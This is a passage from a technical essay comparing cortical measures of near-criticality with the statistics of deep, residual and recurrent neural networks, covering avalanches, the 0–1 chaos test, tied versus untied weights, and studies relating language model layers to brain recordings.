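If a waking cortex and its surroundings ran ten times slower, and researchers adjusted their instruments to match, Toker and colleagues would lower their filter cutoff to a tenth of its frequency, and Maschke and colleagues would allow ten times as long between the events of an avalanche. The Lyapunov exponent per second would fall to a tenth of its value but keep its sign. K would not change, because the 0–1 test works on a numbered series of peaks and troughs. Lempel–Ziv complexity would also stay the same, because it depends on a sequence of symbols, as would the branching ratio and the avalanche exponents, which are pure numbers.

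The evidence for near-criticality therefore depends on relative timing, not on the cortex running at a particular speed. The effects of propofol and xenon on K appeared at different filter cutoffs, so a small change in the filter relative to the brain's rhythms can change a result.

The recordings also give little reason to treat the correlation time as a sign of consciousness. The cat was anaesthetised, yet its correlation time is well within the range for the awake macaques and rats. This comparison is not conclusive, because it relies on a single cat and the recordings came from different brain areas. Experiments with anaesthetics could not cleanly test whether duration is needed, because anaesthetics change how activity develops as well as how fast.

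Duration matters more clearly for what the cortex does. In *Operating in a reverberating regime enables rapid tuning of network states to task requirements*, Wilting, Dehning and colleagues review evidence that different cortical areas combine information over different lengths of time, adapted to their tasks. Speech shows why this would be useful. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) played people a 30-minute podcast of 5,000 words, or one word every 360 milliseconds on average. If the trace of a word faded with a correlation time of 198 milliseconds, about 16% of it would remain when the next word began. With a correlation time of 1 millisecond, nothing would remain, and with one of 50 seconds, the traces of more than a hundred words would overlap.

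This calculation is simplified, but it shows when the functionalist reply succeeds. A language model that reads stored text can run at any speed, because the text is already available. A system that has to follow live speech needs a memory that lasts a suitable number of seconds, but this is because of the speaker's pace, not because criticality is tied to physical time.

### Model layers and cortical delays

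Goldstein and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that layers can correspond to time in the brain. Their participants were nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain, seven of whom had electrodes in the areas of interest. The researchers gave the text of the podcast to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, and tested how well each layer could predict the patients' brain activity:

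1. For each word, they took the model's internal activity at each layer and reduced it to 50 numbers.
2. They fitted a linear model that used these numbers to predict the high-frequency signal at one electrode, averaged over 200 milliseconds.
3. They repeated this for 161 delays, from 2 seconds before the start of the word to 2 seconds after it, always testing the prediction on words they had left out of the fit.
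4. For each layer, they found the delay at which the prediction was best, then calculated the correlation between that delay and the layer's number.

The main analysis used the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had itself predicted correctly.

| Area | Electrodes | Correlation between layer and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
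| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

In the three higher language areas, deeper layers best matched later brain activity. The area near the auditory cortex showed no clear sequence. Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern with a second model, Llama 2. They also tested a simpler explanation, that early layers represent the previous word, late layers the current one, and the layers between them a mixture. They built 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in varying proportions. The real layers matched the order of brain activity significantly better than the artificial ones.

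The correlations are high, but they describe only the order of the best delays, so a value of 0.93 does not mean that the model explains most of the brain's activity. Each layer of GPT-2 XL adds to the result of the one before, so neighbouring layers are similar and the 48 points are not independent. Some groups of layers also shared the same best delay, and the temporal pole had only six electrodes.

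Some of the best delays fell before the word began. Goldstein and colleagues note that these could reflect the brain's prediction of the word or a trace of the words before it, and that their method cannot easily separate the two. They also cite newer research that challenges the idea that layers are fixed stages of language processing. In those studies, what a layer does can change with the input, and the length of the preceding text can change which linguistic features the layers respond to. The match may therefore hold on average even if each layer does not correspond to one particular operation in the brain.

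Even taken at face value, the study supports a shared order between layers and brain responses, but not a fixed time per layer. In the temporal pole, the best delay moved from about 100 milliseconds before the word to about 400 milliseconds after it across the 48 layers, or roughly 10 milliseconds per layer. The same layers covered a significantly narrower range in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, so no single number of milliseconds per layer fits both areas.

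The span in the temporal pole also lasts longer than the average word, so the cortex starts processing the next word before it finishes the last one. Goldstein and colleagues observe that the sequence the model carries out across layers occurs over time within a single cortical area. They suggest that recurrent networks may therefore fit the cortex better.

The study shows when information about a word can be read from the brain signal. It did not examine near-criticality and provides no evidence about it, because it does not show whether small disturbances grow or fade. Networks in the ordered and chaotic phases process their layers in the same order, so either could produce such a match. The method also keeps only the part of the brain signal that the words predict and treats the rest as error, including most of the ongoing fluctuations that researchers use to estimate avalanches and chaos.

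## Whether layers and time steps have the same statistics

The first two views disagree about what is lost when every layer has its own weights. For random networks, this question has a mathematical answer, which depends on what is compared. Tied and untied weights give the same result when two signals are sent through a network and compared in the same layer, or at the same time step, but usually give different results when a single signal's pattern of activity in one layer is compared with its pattern in another.

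### Redrawing the connections at every step

Physicists met this problem long before deep learning, in random Boolean networks, which Stuart Kauffman introduced in 1969 as a model of how genes regulate one another. Each of the N units is on or off and receives input from K randomly chosen units. A randomly chosen rule determines the unit's next state from the states of its inputs. The wiring and rules then stay fixed. Since there are only 2^N possible states, the network must eventually revisit one, and from then on it repeats a cycle. In simulations, the cycles were short for K up to 2, but for K of 3 or more their length grew exponentially with N.

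Derrida and Pomeau (1986), in *Random Networks of Automata*, set out to explain this change. In a fixed network, the state after the first step already depends on the wiring and rules, so one can no longer treat them as random when calculating the next step. Derrida and Pomeau avoided this problem by choosing new wiring and rules at every step, a method called the annealed approximation.

It makes the calculation short. Suppose two states of the network differ in a fraction x of the units. With probability (1 − x)^K, all the inputs to a unit match, and its next state is then the same in both cases. Otherwise a random rule gives different results half the time. The fraction after one step is therefore

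x(t+1) = ½ · [ 1 − (1 − x(t))^K ]

For small x, the right-hand side is about (K/2) · x, so K/2 has the same role as the stretch factor χ₁ in a deep network. Small differences die out if K is below 2 and grow if K is above 2.

A network that gets new connections at every time step is a feedforward network with untied weights, with T time steps as its T layers. Derrida and Pomeau therefore, in effect, worked out ordered and chaotic phases over depth thirty years before Poole and colleagues did so for deep networks.

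To test the approximation, they compared the value at which x settles with earlier simulations of fixed networks of 108 units. For K = 3, the formula gives 0.382, and the simulations gave 0.37 ± 0.08. For K = 5, the figures were 0.481 and 0.485 ± 0.05. At the critical value K = 2, the formula gives 0, and the simulations gave 0.11 ± 0.10.

But the simulations measured the distance between the 24th and 25th states of one network, not between two copies at the same step. *Phase transitions and memory effects in the dynamics of Boolean networks* (Mozeika and Saad, 2011) explains why the numbers still agree, using an exact theory of fixed networks. In a very large fixed network, the correlation between the states at two different times obeys the same equation as the correlation between two copies at one time. With K = 3, two late states of a fixed network therefore differ in about 38% of their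 units. If the connections change at every step, the two states differ in 50% of their units, as two unrelated patterns would.

So the annealed approximation gives the right distance between two copies but generally the wrong correlation between two times. Mozeika and Saad found that it gets both right if every unit follows the same rule, and that it breaks down in models whose units have a strong memory of their own. According to *Perturbation propagation in random and evolved Boolean networks* (2009), it describes the spread of disturbances well in random networks, even small ones, but not in networks produced by simulated evolution. The approximation may also fail in a trained network or a cortex, since learning also selects particular connections.

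*Supercriticality of Annealed Approximations of Boolean Networks* (2010) describes work by Chatterjee and Durrett, who proved that the phase transition lies in the same place when the rules change at every step but the wiring stays fixed.

### One calculation for both architectures

Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021), in *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks*, made the same comparison for neural networks with Gaussian random weights. They describe a single signal by C(a, b), the average over units of the preactivation at a multiplied by the preactivation at b. In a deep network, a and b are layers. In a recurrent network, they are time steps. For very wide networks with input only at the start,

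C(a, b) = M(a, b) · ( σ_b² + σ_w² · E[ φ(h(a−1)) · φ(h(b−1)) ] )

The variables h(a−1) and h(b−1) are Gaussian, with variances and covariance given by C one step earlier. The architectures differ only in M, which is always 1 in a recurrent network with fixed biases. In a deep network, M is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise, because different layers share no weights or biases.

If a = b, M is 1 for both tied and untied networks, and the formula is the length map. Each value of C(a, a) depends only on the one before it, so the correlations between different steps cannot affect it. The same holds for two inputs compared at the same step. Tied and untied networks therefore have the same length map, correlation map, χ₁ and edge of chaos.

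Segadlo and colleagues show that the outputs of infinitely wide networks have the same distribution whether they come from the last of T layers or the last of T time steps, so someone who sees only the final output cannot tell which kind of network produced it. The two kinds of network also make the same predictions if both learn by Bayesian inference, which adjusts a probability distribution over all possible weights.

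A disturbance also fades at the same rate across layers as across time steps. Segadlo and colleagues calculated this rate for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each layer or step multiplies a small change in the size of the signal by a factor F, so the change shrinks by a factor of e over −1/ln F layers or steps. For ReLUs, F = σ_w²/2, so this scale is about 2 layers or steps at σ_w² = 1.2 and diverges at σ_w² = 2.

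With tanh units, this scale peaks near the transition. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lecture notes* that it stays finite because the units saturate. The depth scale ξ_c does diverge, and it is measured in layers in the deep network and in time steps in the recurrent one.

The depth scale of a random deep network equals the time scale, in steps, on which a recurrent network with the same σ_w and σ_b loses the difference between two starting states. The phase transition occurs whether or not the layers share weights. These results are the best mathematical support for the view that layers are time steps.

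For a single signal compared with itself, C(a, b) is zero between any two different layers of the deep network, but generally not between different time steps of the recurrent network. Segadlo and colleagues confirmed both results in 100 simulated networks of each kind, with 2,000 ReLUs and 30 layers or steps. They used σ_w² = 1.6 and σ_b² = 0.2, for which signals settle at q = 1. Even if the recurrent network gets new biases at every step, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.47 between late states. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is above zero, and each unit receives this average through the same weights at every step. Each unit therefore gets a steady input, which differs from unit to unit. In the deep network, this input changes at random from layer to layer.

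Segadlo and colleagues prove that this correlation across time is zero in the recurrent network if the activation function is odd, the input comes only at the first step, and the biases are absent or change independently from step to step. An odd function satisfies φ(−x) = −φ(x), as tanh does, so positive and negative outputs cancel and there is no steady push. The proof goes step by step from the starting state, which is uncorrelated with all later states because it depends on the input weights, and these are independent of the recurrent weights. If two states are uncorrelated, the average of φ(h(a)) · φ(h(b)) is the product of two averages that are both zero, so the next two states are uncorrelated too.

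Physicists often study this case, a tanh network without biases, where tying the weights doesn't change any of these averages. The exception doesn't cover networks that keep receiving correlated input, as the cortex does.

### A linear example

The difference is easiest to see in a network whose units simply pass on their preactivations, so that φ(x) = x. Let σ_w² = 0.5 and σ_b² = 0.5. The length map is then

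q(l+1) = 0.5 · q(l) + 0.5

and every signal settles at q = 1, with tied or untied weights. The stretch factor is 0.5, so the squared difference between two signals halves at each step. After ten steps 0.1% of it remains, and the depth scale is 1.4 steps or layers.

If a signal starts with q = 1 and the network has tied weights and fixed biases, the correlation between one state and the next obeys the same equation as q, but starts from 0. It rises through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1. The network settles into a fixed point, a pattern that the weights and biases turn into itself, so the units stop changing.

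With untied weights and biases, the correlation between neighbouring layers is 0 throughout the network, so each layer's activity pattern does not resemble the previous one. Only the geometry reaches a fixed point, meaning that all patterns have the same size and any two inputs lead to nearly the same pattern in any given layer.

The weights and the biases contribute separately, which gives four cases:

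| | Same biases at every step or layer | New biases at every step or layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | 1 | 0 |
| Untied weights | 0.5 | 0 |

*Correlation between two late states of one signal in the linear example.*

All four cases have the same χ₁ and the same depth scale, so neither quantity determines how strongly a network's activity resembles its own past. The comparison favours the view that time requires reusing the same units, because only the network with tied weights and fixed biases settles into a fixed pattern. Its activity then correlates perfectly with its own past, but this does not indicate rich dynamics. The final pattern depends only on the weights and biases, so it carries no information about the input, and electrodes in a cortex in this state would all record flat lines.

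The zeros in the table also depend on the networks' weights being positive as often as negative. The branching model of Wilting and Priesemann, in which activity changes by a factor m per step, tracks only the total number of spikes. If the connections changed at every step, this total would still depend on the previous one in the same way. In a layered network that followed this rule and received some extra spikes from outside in every layer, correlations in total activity would fall by the factor m per layer. For this one measure, a correlation over depth has the same form as a correlation over time, even with untied connections.

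### The chaotic phase

A linear network cannot be chaotic, because its signals grow without limit once σ_w² exceeds 1. In a tanh network, signals stay bounded. With tied weights and fixed biases, the correlation between the activity at two times follows the same map as the correlation between two inputs, so it settles at the same value. That value is 1 in the ordered phase, where the activity comes to rest, and between 0 and 1 in the chaotic phase, where the activity never stops changing.

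The value does not depend on how far apart the two times are, as long as they differ and both are late. *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics* describes the activity in this regime as a constant pattern plus white noise, which is uncorrelated from one step to the next. Each unit fluctuates around its own constant level. The fluctuations come from the network's fixed rule, but in an infinitely wide network they have the statistics of random numbers.

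Close to the transition, the depth scale is very long, yet the fluctuations of a truly recurrent network are still uncorrelated from one step to the next. The depth scale measures how long the network takes to settle into its long-run behaviour and how long a difference between two copies of the network lasts, not the correlation time of the fluctuations. Reusing the weights at each step does not produce a long correlation time either.

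Sompolinsky and colleagues' 1988 model includes the missing feature, a unit that keeps part of its own activity. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) credits the model with a lasting influence on the field. Its weights are fixed and time is continuous, so a unit's activity changes gradually instead of being replaced at every step. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) explains how the two phases differ in the covariance between a unit's activity at two times. Once the network has settled, this covariance depends only on the interval between those times. It is the same for every interval at a fixed point, but in the chaotic phase of the 1988 model it falls off smoothly as the interval grows. The correlation time in that phase grows without limit as the weights approach their critical strength from above.

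*A view of Neural Networks as dynamical systems* (2009) notes that a network's average activity can be constant while the network is chaotic, and that the chaotic regime is visible in the covariance over time. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (2026) extends the 1988 model by adding noise that is itself correlated in time, and calculates the network's resulting correlation time.

This correlation time is the nearest equivalent in these models to what neuroscientists estimate from the cortex, and it diverges at the edge of chaos. An ordinary deep network has no equivalent, because a single input produces only a series of unrelated patterns. This result supports the requirement that connections be reused, but units must also keep some of their own state.

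### What the averages leave out

These results hold for infinitely wide networks. In networks of ordinary width, tied weights affect even quantities within a single step. Segadlo and colleagues calculated how much signal size varies from one random network to another. Each layer of a deep network adds its own independent deviation from the average, whereas in a recurrent network the same random weights act at every step, so the deviations are correlated and build up. The variation shrinks as 1/N in both, but was larger in the recurrent networks throughout.

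Some simulated recurrent networks departed from the theory at σ_w² = 1.73, with ReLUs and no biases. The theory predicts stable activity in this case, but each unit's activity fluctuated around its own set point, which added a constant to the correlation across time. The effect weakened as the width rose from 1,000 to 10,000 units, and the deep networks did not show it.

The critical point also varies. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* compares linear networks with fixed and redrawn weights over 100 steps. A few of the weights are far stronger than the rest, as in the cortex. With 3,000 units and redrawn weights, activity switched sharply from dying out to growing at the weight strength the theory predicted. Each network with fixed weights switched just as sharply, but at its own weight strength. These strengths were scattered around the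 prediction, more widely in networks of 100 units. A deep network passes its signal through many different matrices, so their differences average out. A brain has one set of connections at a time, so its critical point may differ from the one predicted by averaging over all similar networks.

The annealed approximation cannot describe cycles either. Derrida and Pomeau note that their model changes its rule at every step and so has no cycles, unlike a fixed Boolean network. This matters for cortical measures of long-run behaviour under a single rule, such as the 0–1 test for chaos.

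### Residual networks

The running state of a residual network gives every unit a history, even with untied weights, so the activity can be correlated across depth. To see how strongly, let s(l) be the running state at layer l and u(l) what the layer adds to it:

s(l+1) = s(l) + u(l)

For a later layer m, the state is the earlier state plus everything added in between:

s(m) = s(l) + u(l) + u(l+1) + … + u(m−1)

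Multiply both sides by s(l) and average over the units. The first term gives q_l, the mean squared size of the running state at layer l. The others average to zero if each addition comes from new random weights and is as likely to be positive as negative. The full residual networks of Yang and Schoenholz meet this condition, because a second random matrix multiplies the output of the units before it joins the running state. Their simpler version has no such matrix and meets the condition only for odd activation functions. Dividing by the sizes of the two states gives

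correlation(l, m) = q_l / √(q_l · q_m) = √(q_l / q_m)

A residual network carries its earlier states forward, and their influence fades only as fast as the running state grows. This weakens the claim that a unit in a forward pass takes one value and has no history.

However, the memory is usually not stationary, meaning that it depends on where in the network one looks and not only on the distance between the layers. With tanh units, each layer adds a roughly constant amount to the squared size, so q grows in proportion to depth once the network is deep enough. The correlation is then about √(l/m):

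| Earlier layer | Later layer | Layers between them | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 0.32 |

The correlation between two layers ten apart is very different near the start of the network and near the end. A random walk behaves the same way, since ten more steps matter less the longer the walk has lasted. A single correlation time describes a recording only if its statistics stay much the same throughout, so no single correlation depth can describe such a network.

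Some residual networks do have a stationary memory, meaning that the correlation between the states at layers l and m depends only on the gap m − l. In one with ReLUs and no biases, each layer multiplies the squared size of the running state by a constant factor R, and the correlation is R^(−(m−l)/2). For R = 1.1, it falls by a factor of e every 21 layers. The state grows exponentially, but rescaling it to a fixed size after every layer would stop this without changing the correlation.

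In this network, each layer also multiplies the squared size of a small difference between two signals by R. After rescaling, small differences neither grow nor shrink, which puts the network at the edge of chaos for every value of R. Its depth scale is infinite, but its correlation depth can be 21 layers or any other number, depending on how much each layer adds. The length of a residual network's memory across layers is therefore not evidence of whether the network is near-critical.

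These formulas describe networks before training. Training can make what one layer adds depend on what earlier layers added, and the terms that averaged to zero before training may then have a nonzero average.

### Recurrent circuits that work as chains

The resemblance also runs in the other direction, since a circuit full of feedback connections can behave like a series of layers. Two units are enough to show it. Let E be excitatory and I inhibitory. E sends its activity to itself and to I with weight ½, and I does the same with weight −½. Both units then have the same next state:

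E(t+1) = I(t+1) = ½ · [ E(t) − I(t) ]

Activity here means the deviation from a resting level, so it can be negative. If E starts at 1 and I at −1, both are at 1 after one step and at 0 after two. Although each unit is connected to the other and to itself, the activity passes through two patterns in a fixed order. The first pattern, in which the units differ, drives the second, in which they agree. The second drives nothing, so it does not act back on the first.

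With N units, a circuit can contain a chain of up to N such patterns. An initial disturbance then lasts at most N steps, just as a signal in a network of N layers does. The disturbance may grow along the way, although the long-run response to any disturbance is zero.

Surya Ganguli, Dongsung Huh and Haim Sompolinsky showed in *Memory traces in dynamical systems* (2008) that a noisy linear network remembers its recent input best when it contains a feedforward chain. They measured the total information about past inputs in the network's present state, relative to the quality of the input. If the network's activity patterns do not feed into one another, this total is exactly 1, however many neurons there are. The upper limit for a network of N neurons is N, and to reach it the network must contain a hidden feedforward chain that amplifies the signal as it passes. If the neurons saturate, the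 limit falls to the order of √N.

*Memory without feedback in a neural network* (Goldman, 2009) applied the idea to short-term memory in the brain. Goldman showed that a chain of patterns can sustain activity after a stimulus ends, which neuroscientists had mostly attributed to neurons exciting one another. This other mechanism can work both in circuits with feedforward wiring and in recurrent circuits that work in a feedforward way. If each stage holds the activity for about 100 milliseconds, 50 stages are enough for five seconds.

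To sustain activity, a loop has to be tuned close to the balance between decay and growth, but in a chain the duration depends on the number of stages, so lasting activity does not show that a circuit is near-critical. These findings favour the view that layers are time steps, because they show that a living circuit could run a process with the same form as a forward pass, with patterns in place of layers.

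An electrode would still record different activity in the circuit than in a layered network. In the two-unit example, E is active in both stages, so its activity at one step is related to its activity at the next, whereas each stage of a layered network has its own units. The circuit can also take in a new input at every step while earlier inputs are still passing through the same neurons. Its activity can then last as long as the input does, although the trace of each input is gone after N steps.

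## Whether the cortical measures can be taken across layers

Neuroscientists infer that the cortex is near-critical from particular measurements. If layers are time steps, the same measurements should be possible across layers instead of over time. Physicists have already tried to measure avalanches this way.

### Avalanches over depth

In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Arsham Ghavasieh and colleagues sent signals through random tanh networks and followed the signal strength, √q(l), from layer to layer. An avalanche starts when the input enters and ends when the strength first drops below its input value. Its duration is the number of layers before that drop, and its size is the total excess over the input value in those layers.

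Each input therefore produces at most one avalanche, but a single EEG recording contains many. A cortical avalanche also spreads among electrodes that are quiet most of the time, whereas an avalanche in a tanh network is a rise in the combined activity of units that are all active in every layer.

The networks had 3,000 layers of 25 to 1,000 units each and no biases. All inputs had the same strength but pointed in random directions. Ghavasieh and colleagues drew new weights after every 5,000 inputs and continued until they had about four million avalanches, which required at least 800 networks. For each width they chose the weight variance, slightly above 1, that gave the straightest power laws. This selection partly accounts for the power laws, so the relation between the exponents is a fairer test.

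| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Size exponent τ, extrapolated to infinite width | 1.34 |
| Duration exponent α, extrapolated to infinite width | 1.53 |
| Growth of size with duration, δ, fitted at width 1,000 | 1.53 |
| δ predicted from the other two exponents at width 1,000 | 1.59 |
| δ that best makes avalanches of all durations the same shape | 1.58 ± 0.11 |

The three values of δ agree fairly well. The exponents also match those of Barkhausen noise, the crackling a magnetic material produces as its magnetisation changes.

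Residual networks gave a different result, with δ about 2, the value for mean-field directed percolation. Ghavasieh and colleagues tested three untrained residual networks for image recognition and counted every operation as a layer, which made 60 to 464 layers. Because the signal strength jumps from one operation to the next, they set a separate threshold for each operation, based on the average signal strength there in 10,000 trial runs. The power laws were less clear than in the plain networks, especially for large avalanches.

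Avalanche measurements also show a second boundary in deep networks. The edge of chaos concerns the difference between two signals, while avalanches depend on the strength of one. In tanh networks, the two transitions coincide only at σ_w = 1 without biases. With biases, the edge of chaos continues as a line, but the avalanche transition becomes a smooth peak where signal strength is most sensitive to the weights. The peak's position correlated with where training began to succeed, at 0.98 and 0.99 on two image datasets. This helps explain why some networks on the edge of chaos train badly.

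Ghavasieh and colleagues call networks near this peak quasi-critical, a term they take from neuroscience. They conclude that the similarities between brains and deep networks are "not merely superficial, but fundamental", and that the same physical laws determine where both are most sensitive. They apply this conclusion to networks at the start of training, and do not expect trained networks in general to stay near criticality, because a task introduces its own scales. Vock and Meisel saw networks drift into chaos during ordinary training, which supports this caveat.

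### Where the exponents come from

Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, traces the exponents to a random walk. When signals are weak, tanh passes them on almost unchanged. Each layer then multiplies q by σ_w² times an average of N squared random numbers. This average varies around 1 by about √(2/N), or 4.5% at a width of 1,000. The logarithm of q therefore takes a random step at every layer:

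ln q(l+1) ≈ ln q(l) + (σ_w² − 1 − 1/N) + √(2/N) · η(l)

where η(l) is a new standard Gaussian number for each layer. The term in brackets is a steady drift, which vanishes when σ_w² is 1 + 1/N. An avalanche is the part of the walk before it first falls below its starting level.

The exponents then follow from standard results on random walks:

- **Duration:** The chance that a walk without drift has stayed above its starting level for D steps falls as 1/√D. Durations therefore follow a power law with α = 3/2.
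- **Growth of size with duration:** In D steps the walk typically rises to a height of order √D, so the area under it is of order D · √D. This gives δ = 3/2.
- **Size:** If avalanches of duration D have sizes close to D^δ, a power law for durations becomes one for sizes, with τ = 1 + (α − 1)/δ = 4/3.

The last step is the scaling relation rearranged. It holds for any process in which durations follow a power law and size depends closely on duration, so passing this test is only modest evidence of criticality.

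Ghavasieh checked the theory by simulating the equation for q alone, drawing new random numbers at every step and resetting q whenever it fell below the threshold. The simulation ran for 200 million steps. It reproduced the power laws, the scaling relation and the common avalanche shape, although it contained no connected units. With another activation function, the exponents changed to 3/2 for size and 2 for duration, the values for directed percolation.

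Systems with the same exponents belong to one universality class, so the same coarse description fits them all near the transition. Depth plays the full role of time in this description, which supports the view that layers are time steps. But universality classes exist because most details of a system do not affect its exponents, so we cannot tell from the exponents whether the randomness comes from new weights in each layer or from neurons acting on one another. A network can also change class when only its activation function changes.

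The cortex's class is also uncertain. Maschke and colleagues write that it is still unclear what values to expect in the brain. In their recordings, avalanche sizes followed a power law with a cutoff in all 15 people under anaesthesia but in only 10 of the 15 while awake, so the presence of such a power law does not show that a person is conscious.

A network that runs in time does not necessarily produce cortex-like avalanches either. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) measured avalanches over real time steps in networks during training. The smallest network had power-law avalanche sizes at its best stage of training, but the exponent varied considerably with the threshold for counting a unit as active. Larger networks stayed subcritical.

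### The 0–1 test and the numbering of units

The 0–1 test, which distinguishes regular from chaotic motion, requires a series of values of one quantity. In a plain feedforward network, the outputs of unit 5 in layers 1, 2, 3 and so on don't form such a series, because these units share only their number. Reordering the units in any layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes.

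Reordering the units can change the test's result from regular to chaotic. For example, in a network with 65 layers of 1,000 units and outputs spread between −1 and 1, one could give the number 5 to the unit in each layer whose output is closest to the next point on a smooth wave. The series for unit 5 would then look regular, and K would be close to 0. If one instead chose units that follow a chaotic sequence, K would be close to 1, even though the network, input and output are the same. In the cortex, researchers can't reorder signals this way because an electrode's position determines which signal belongs to which channel.

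Keeping the software's unit numbering does not solve the problem. In a random network with biases, the activity patterns of different layers are uncorrelated, so the outputs of unit 5 from layer to layer resemble a list of random numbers. Random numbers make the walker in the 0–1 test drift away just as chaos does, so K would be close to 1 in both the ordered and chaotic phases.

A summary of the whole layer, such as its signal strength, gives one value per layer and does not depend on how the layer's units are numbered. But the test assumes a mainly deterministic signal. Toker and colleagues compared their recordings with artificial series and found that most of the signals met this condition. In a wide random network, the signal strength soon settles, and the remaining variation from layer to layer behaves as noise because it comes from the random draw of the weights.

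The same check can be made for the other cortical measures:

| Measure | What it would use in a plain network | Does it depend on the numbering? |
|---|---|---|
| Avalanche size and duration | Signal strength in each layer | No |
| Branching ratio | Total activity in one layer divided by that in the layer before | No |
| Fano factor, the variance of total activity divided by its mean | Total activity in each layer | No |
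| Lyapunov exponent from two runs | The distance between two signals in the same layer | No |
| Avalanche repertoire, the set of different patterns of active electrodes | Which units are active in each avalanche | Yes |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | A sequence of ones and zeros for each unit | Yes |
| K from the 0–1 test | The output of one unit in successive layers | Yes |

Residual networks largely avoid this problem because each layer adds a change to a running state, so unit 5 is the same unit before and after the layer. Any renumbering of the units must be the same at every layer, so it leaves each unit's series intact.

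*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) followed such series in the 32-layer language model Llama 3.1 8B. It recorded the running state twice in each layer, which gave 64 values for each of the 4,096 units. Across 1,000 text samples, the correlation between a unit's successive values was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and increased with depth.

Fernando and Guitchounts then plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from layer to layer. The path made about 10.7 turns on average, but about zero when they put the layers in random order, so the turns depend on the order of the layers. They compare these paths to unstable periodic orbits. That is harder to establish, because a value that rises and falls traces turns in such a plot whether or not it would ever repeat, and the series ends after 64 points.

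The running state also has no preferred set of axes. One could describe it with different combinations of units, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's output unchanged. An EEG electrode likewise records a mixture of sources, so the lack of preferred axes does not rule out the 0–1 test. But a value of K would be convincing only if many combinations gave similar values.

### Is a network too short?

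A forward pass can be long enough for the 0–1 test, judged against a single window of a recording. Toker and colleagues tested the peaks and troughs of the slow wave, and each 10-second window had at most about 65 of them. A network of 65 layers gives a series of the same length. The series from Llama has 64 points, and the largest residual network of Ghavasieh and colleagues has 464 operations.

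However, neuroscientists combine many windows. Maschke and colleagues averaged K over about 26 windows per recording, since each recording had an average of 265 seconds of clean EEG. A wave limited to 3.27 Hz would have about 1,700 peaks and troughs in 265 seconds. When Toker and colleagues tested whether individual patients had changed as they regained consciousness, they resampled the data in blocks of three windows, or 30 seconds, because neighbouring windows are not independent.

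Running 26 inputs through a 65-layer network would give just as many values, but as 26 records of the same 65 stages instead of one long record. Each forward pass starts again at the first layer, whereas each window of a brain recording continues from the one before. This matters because K separates order from chaos more clearly as a series gets longer. Researchers can get a longer series from the same brain by recording for longer, but getting one from a network means adding layers, which produces a different network.

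Layers may also be a poor substitute for well-spaced data points. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that a linear formula can predict a transformer layer's activity almost perfectly from that of the layer before, and that many layers can be removed with little loss of performance. Successive layers therefore seem to add little new information. Sampling too often can bring K close to 0 even in a chaotic system, and measuring K across the layers of a trained transformer could produce the same error.

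For language models, another option is to use tokens as time steps. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded 128 units in four layers of GPT-2-medium while it generated 256 tokens. Here layers correspond to electrode sites in the brain. Ugail and Howard combined two measures from brain research, one of long-range correlation and one of how much synchrony between channels varies. The combined score was higher when the model answered reasoning prompts than when it repeated a word or picked tokens almost at random.

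The score also fell when Ugail and Howard damaged layers 20 to 23, although they recorded only from layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. Within one forward pass, damage to a later layer cannot affect an earlier one, so the damage must have acted through the generated text, which passes through the model again from the first layer. A recording across the layers of a single pass cannot detect this influence over time. Ugail and Howard note that a few hundred tokens is short compared with the minutes or hours of a typical brain recording, and they do not take the score as a sign of experience.

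### Averages over inputs and averages over time

Averages over many cases can replace averages over time only if each case, followed for long enough, would go through the same range of states as the whole group. Physicists call such a system ergodic. For example, a hundred people who each toss a coin once get about as many heads as one person who tosses a coin a hundred times. But a survey of a hundred people's eye colours can't show how one person's eyes change over a hundred days.

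Ghavasieh and colleagues sampled avalanches across inputs and draws of the weights. In random networks of unlimited depth, an average across layers can replace an average across inputs and draws. Each layer's weights come from the same distribution, and the group's single run of 200 million steps gave nearly the same exponents as the four million avalanches from separate inputs. A single pass through a deep enough random network would therefore show the same statistics, provided that the signal restarted after each avalanche.

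Networks in practical use are much shallower. Training also gives each layer a different task, so successive layers are no longer samples from one distribution. Vock and Meisel measure activity by how much a unit's output varies across a batch of images. This measure remains useful after training, but it cannot substitute for variation over time.

The two kinds of average also serve different purposes. Averaging over many inputs and networks can show which weight variance puts a family of random networks near the transition, but a doctor with an unresponsive patient wants to know the current state of that patient's brain. Toker and colleagues also compared people when they tested for an inverted U, but they calculated each person's value from a recording of that person over time.

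One wide random network is enough to estimate the mean squared signal q(l) and the stretch factor χ₁, but avalanches consist of random variation in the signal. The steps of this random walk shrink as 1/√N, where N is the network's width, so avalanches disappear in the limit of infinite width unless the weight variance moves closer to its critical value as the network widens.

### A pulse between layers

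The response to a magnetic pulse is the cortical measure that best survives the move to layers. It has a definite beginning, it lasts only a fraction of a second, and theories of criticality predict how it should spread. A network allows an even cleaner version of the experiment:

1. Run the network on an input and record every layer.
2. Run it again on the same input, but add a small change to one layer.
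3. Subtract the first record from the second, layer by layer.
4. Mark the units whose activity changed by more than a threshold, and calculate the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the resulting pattern.

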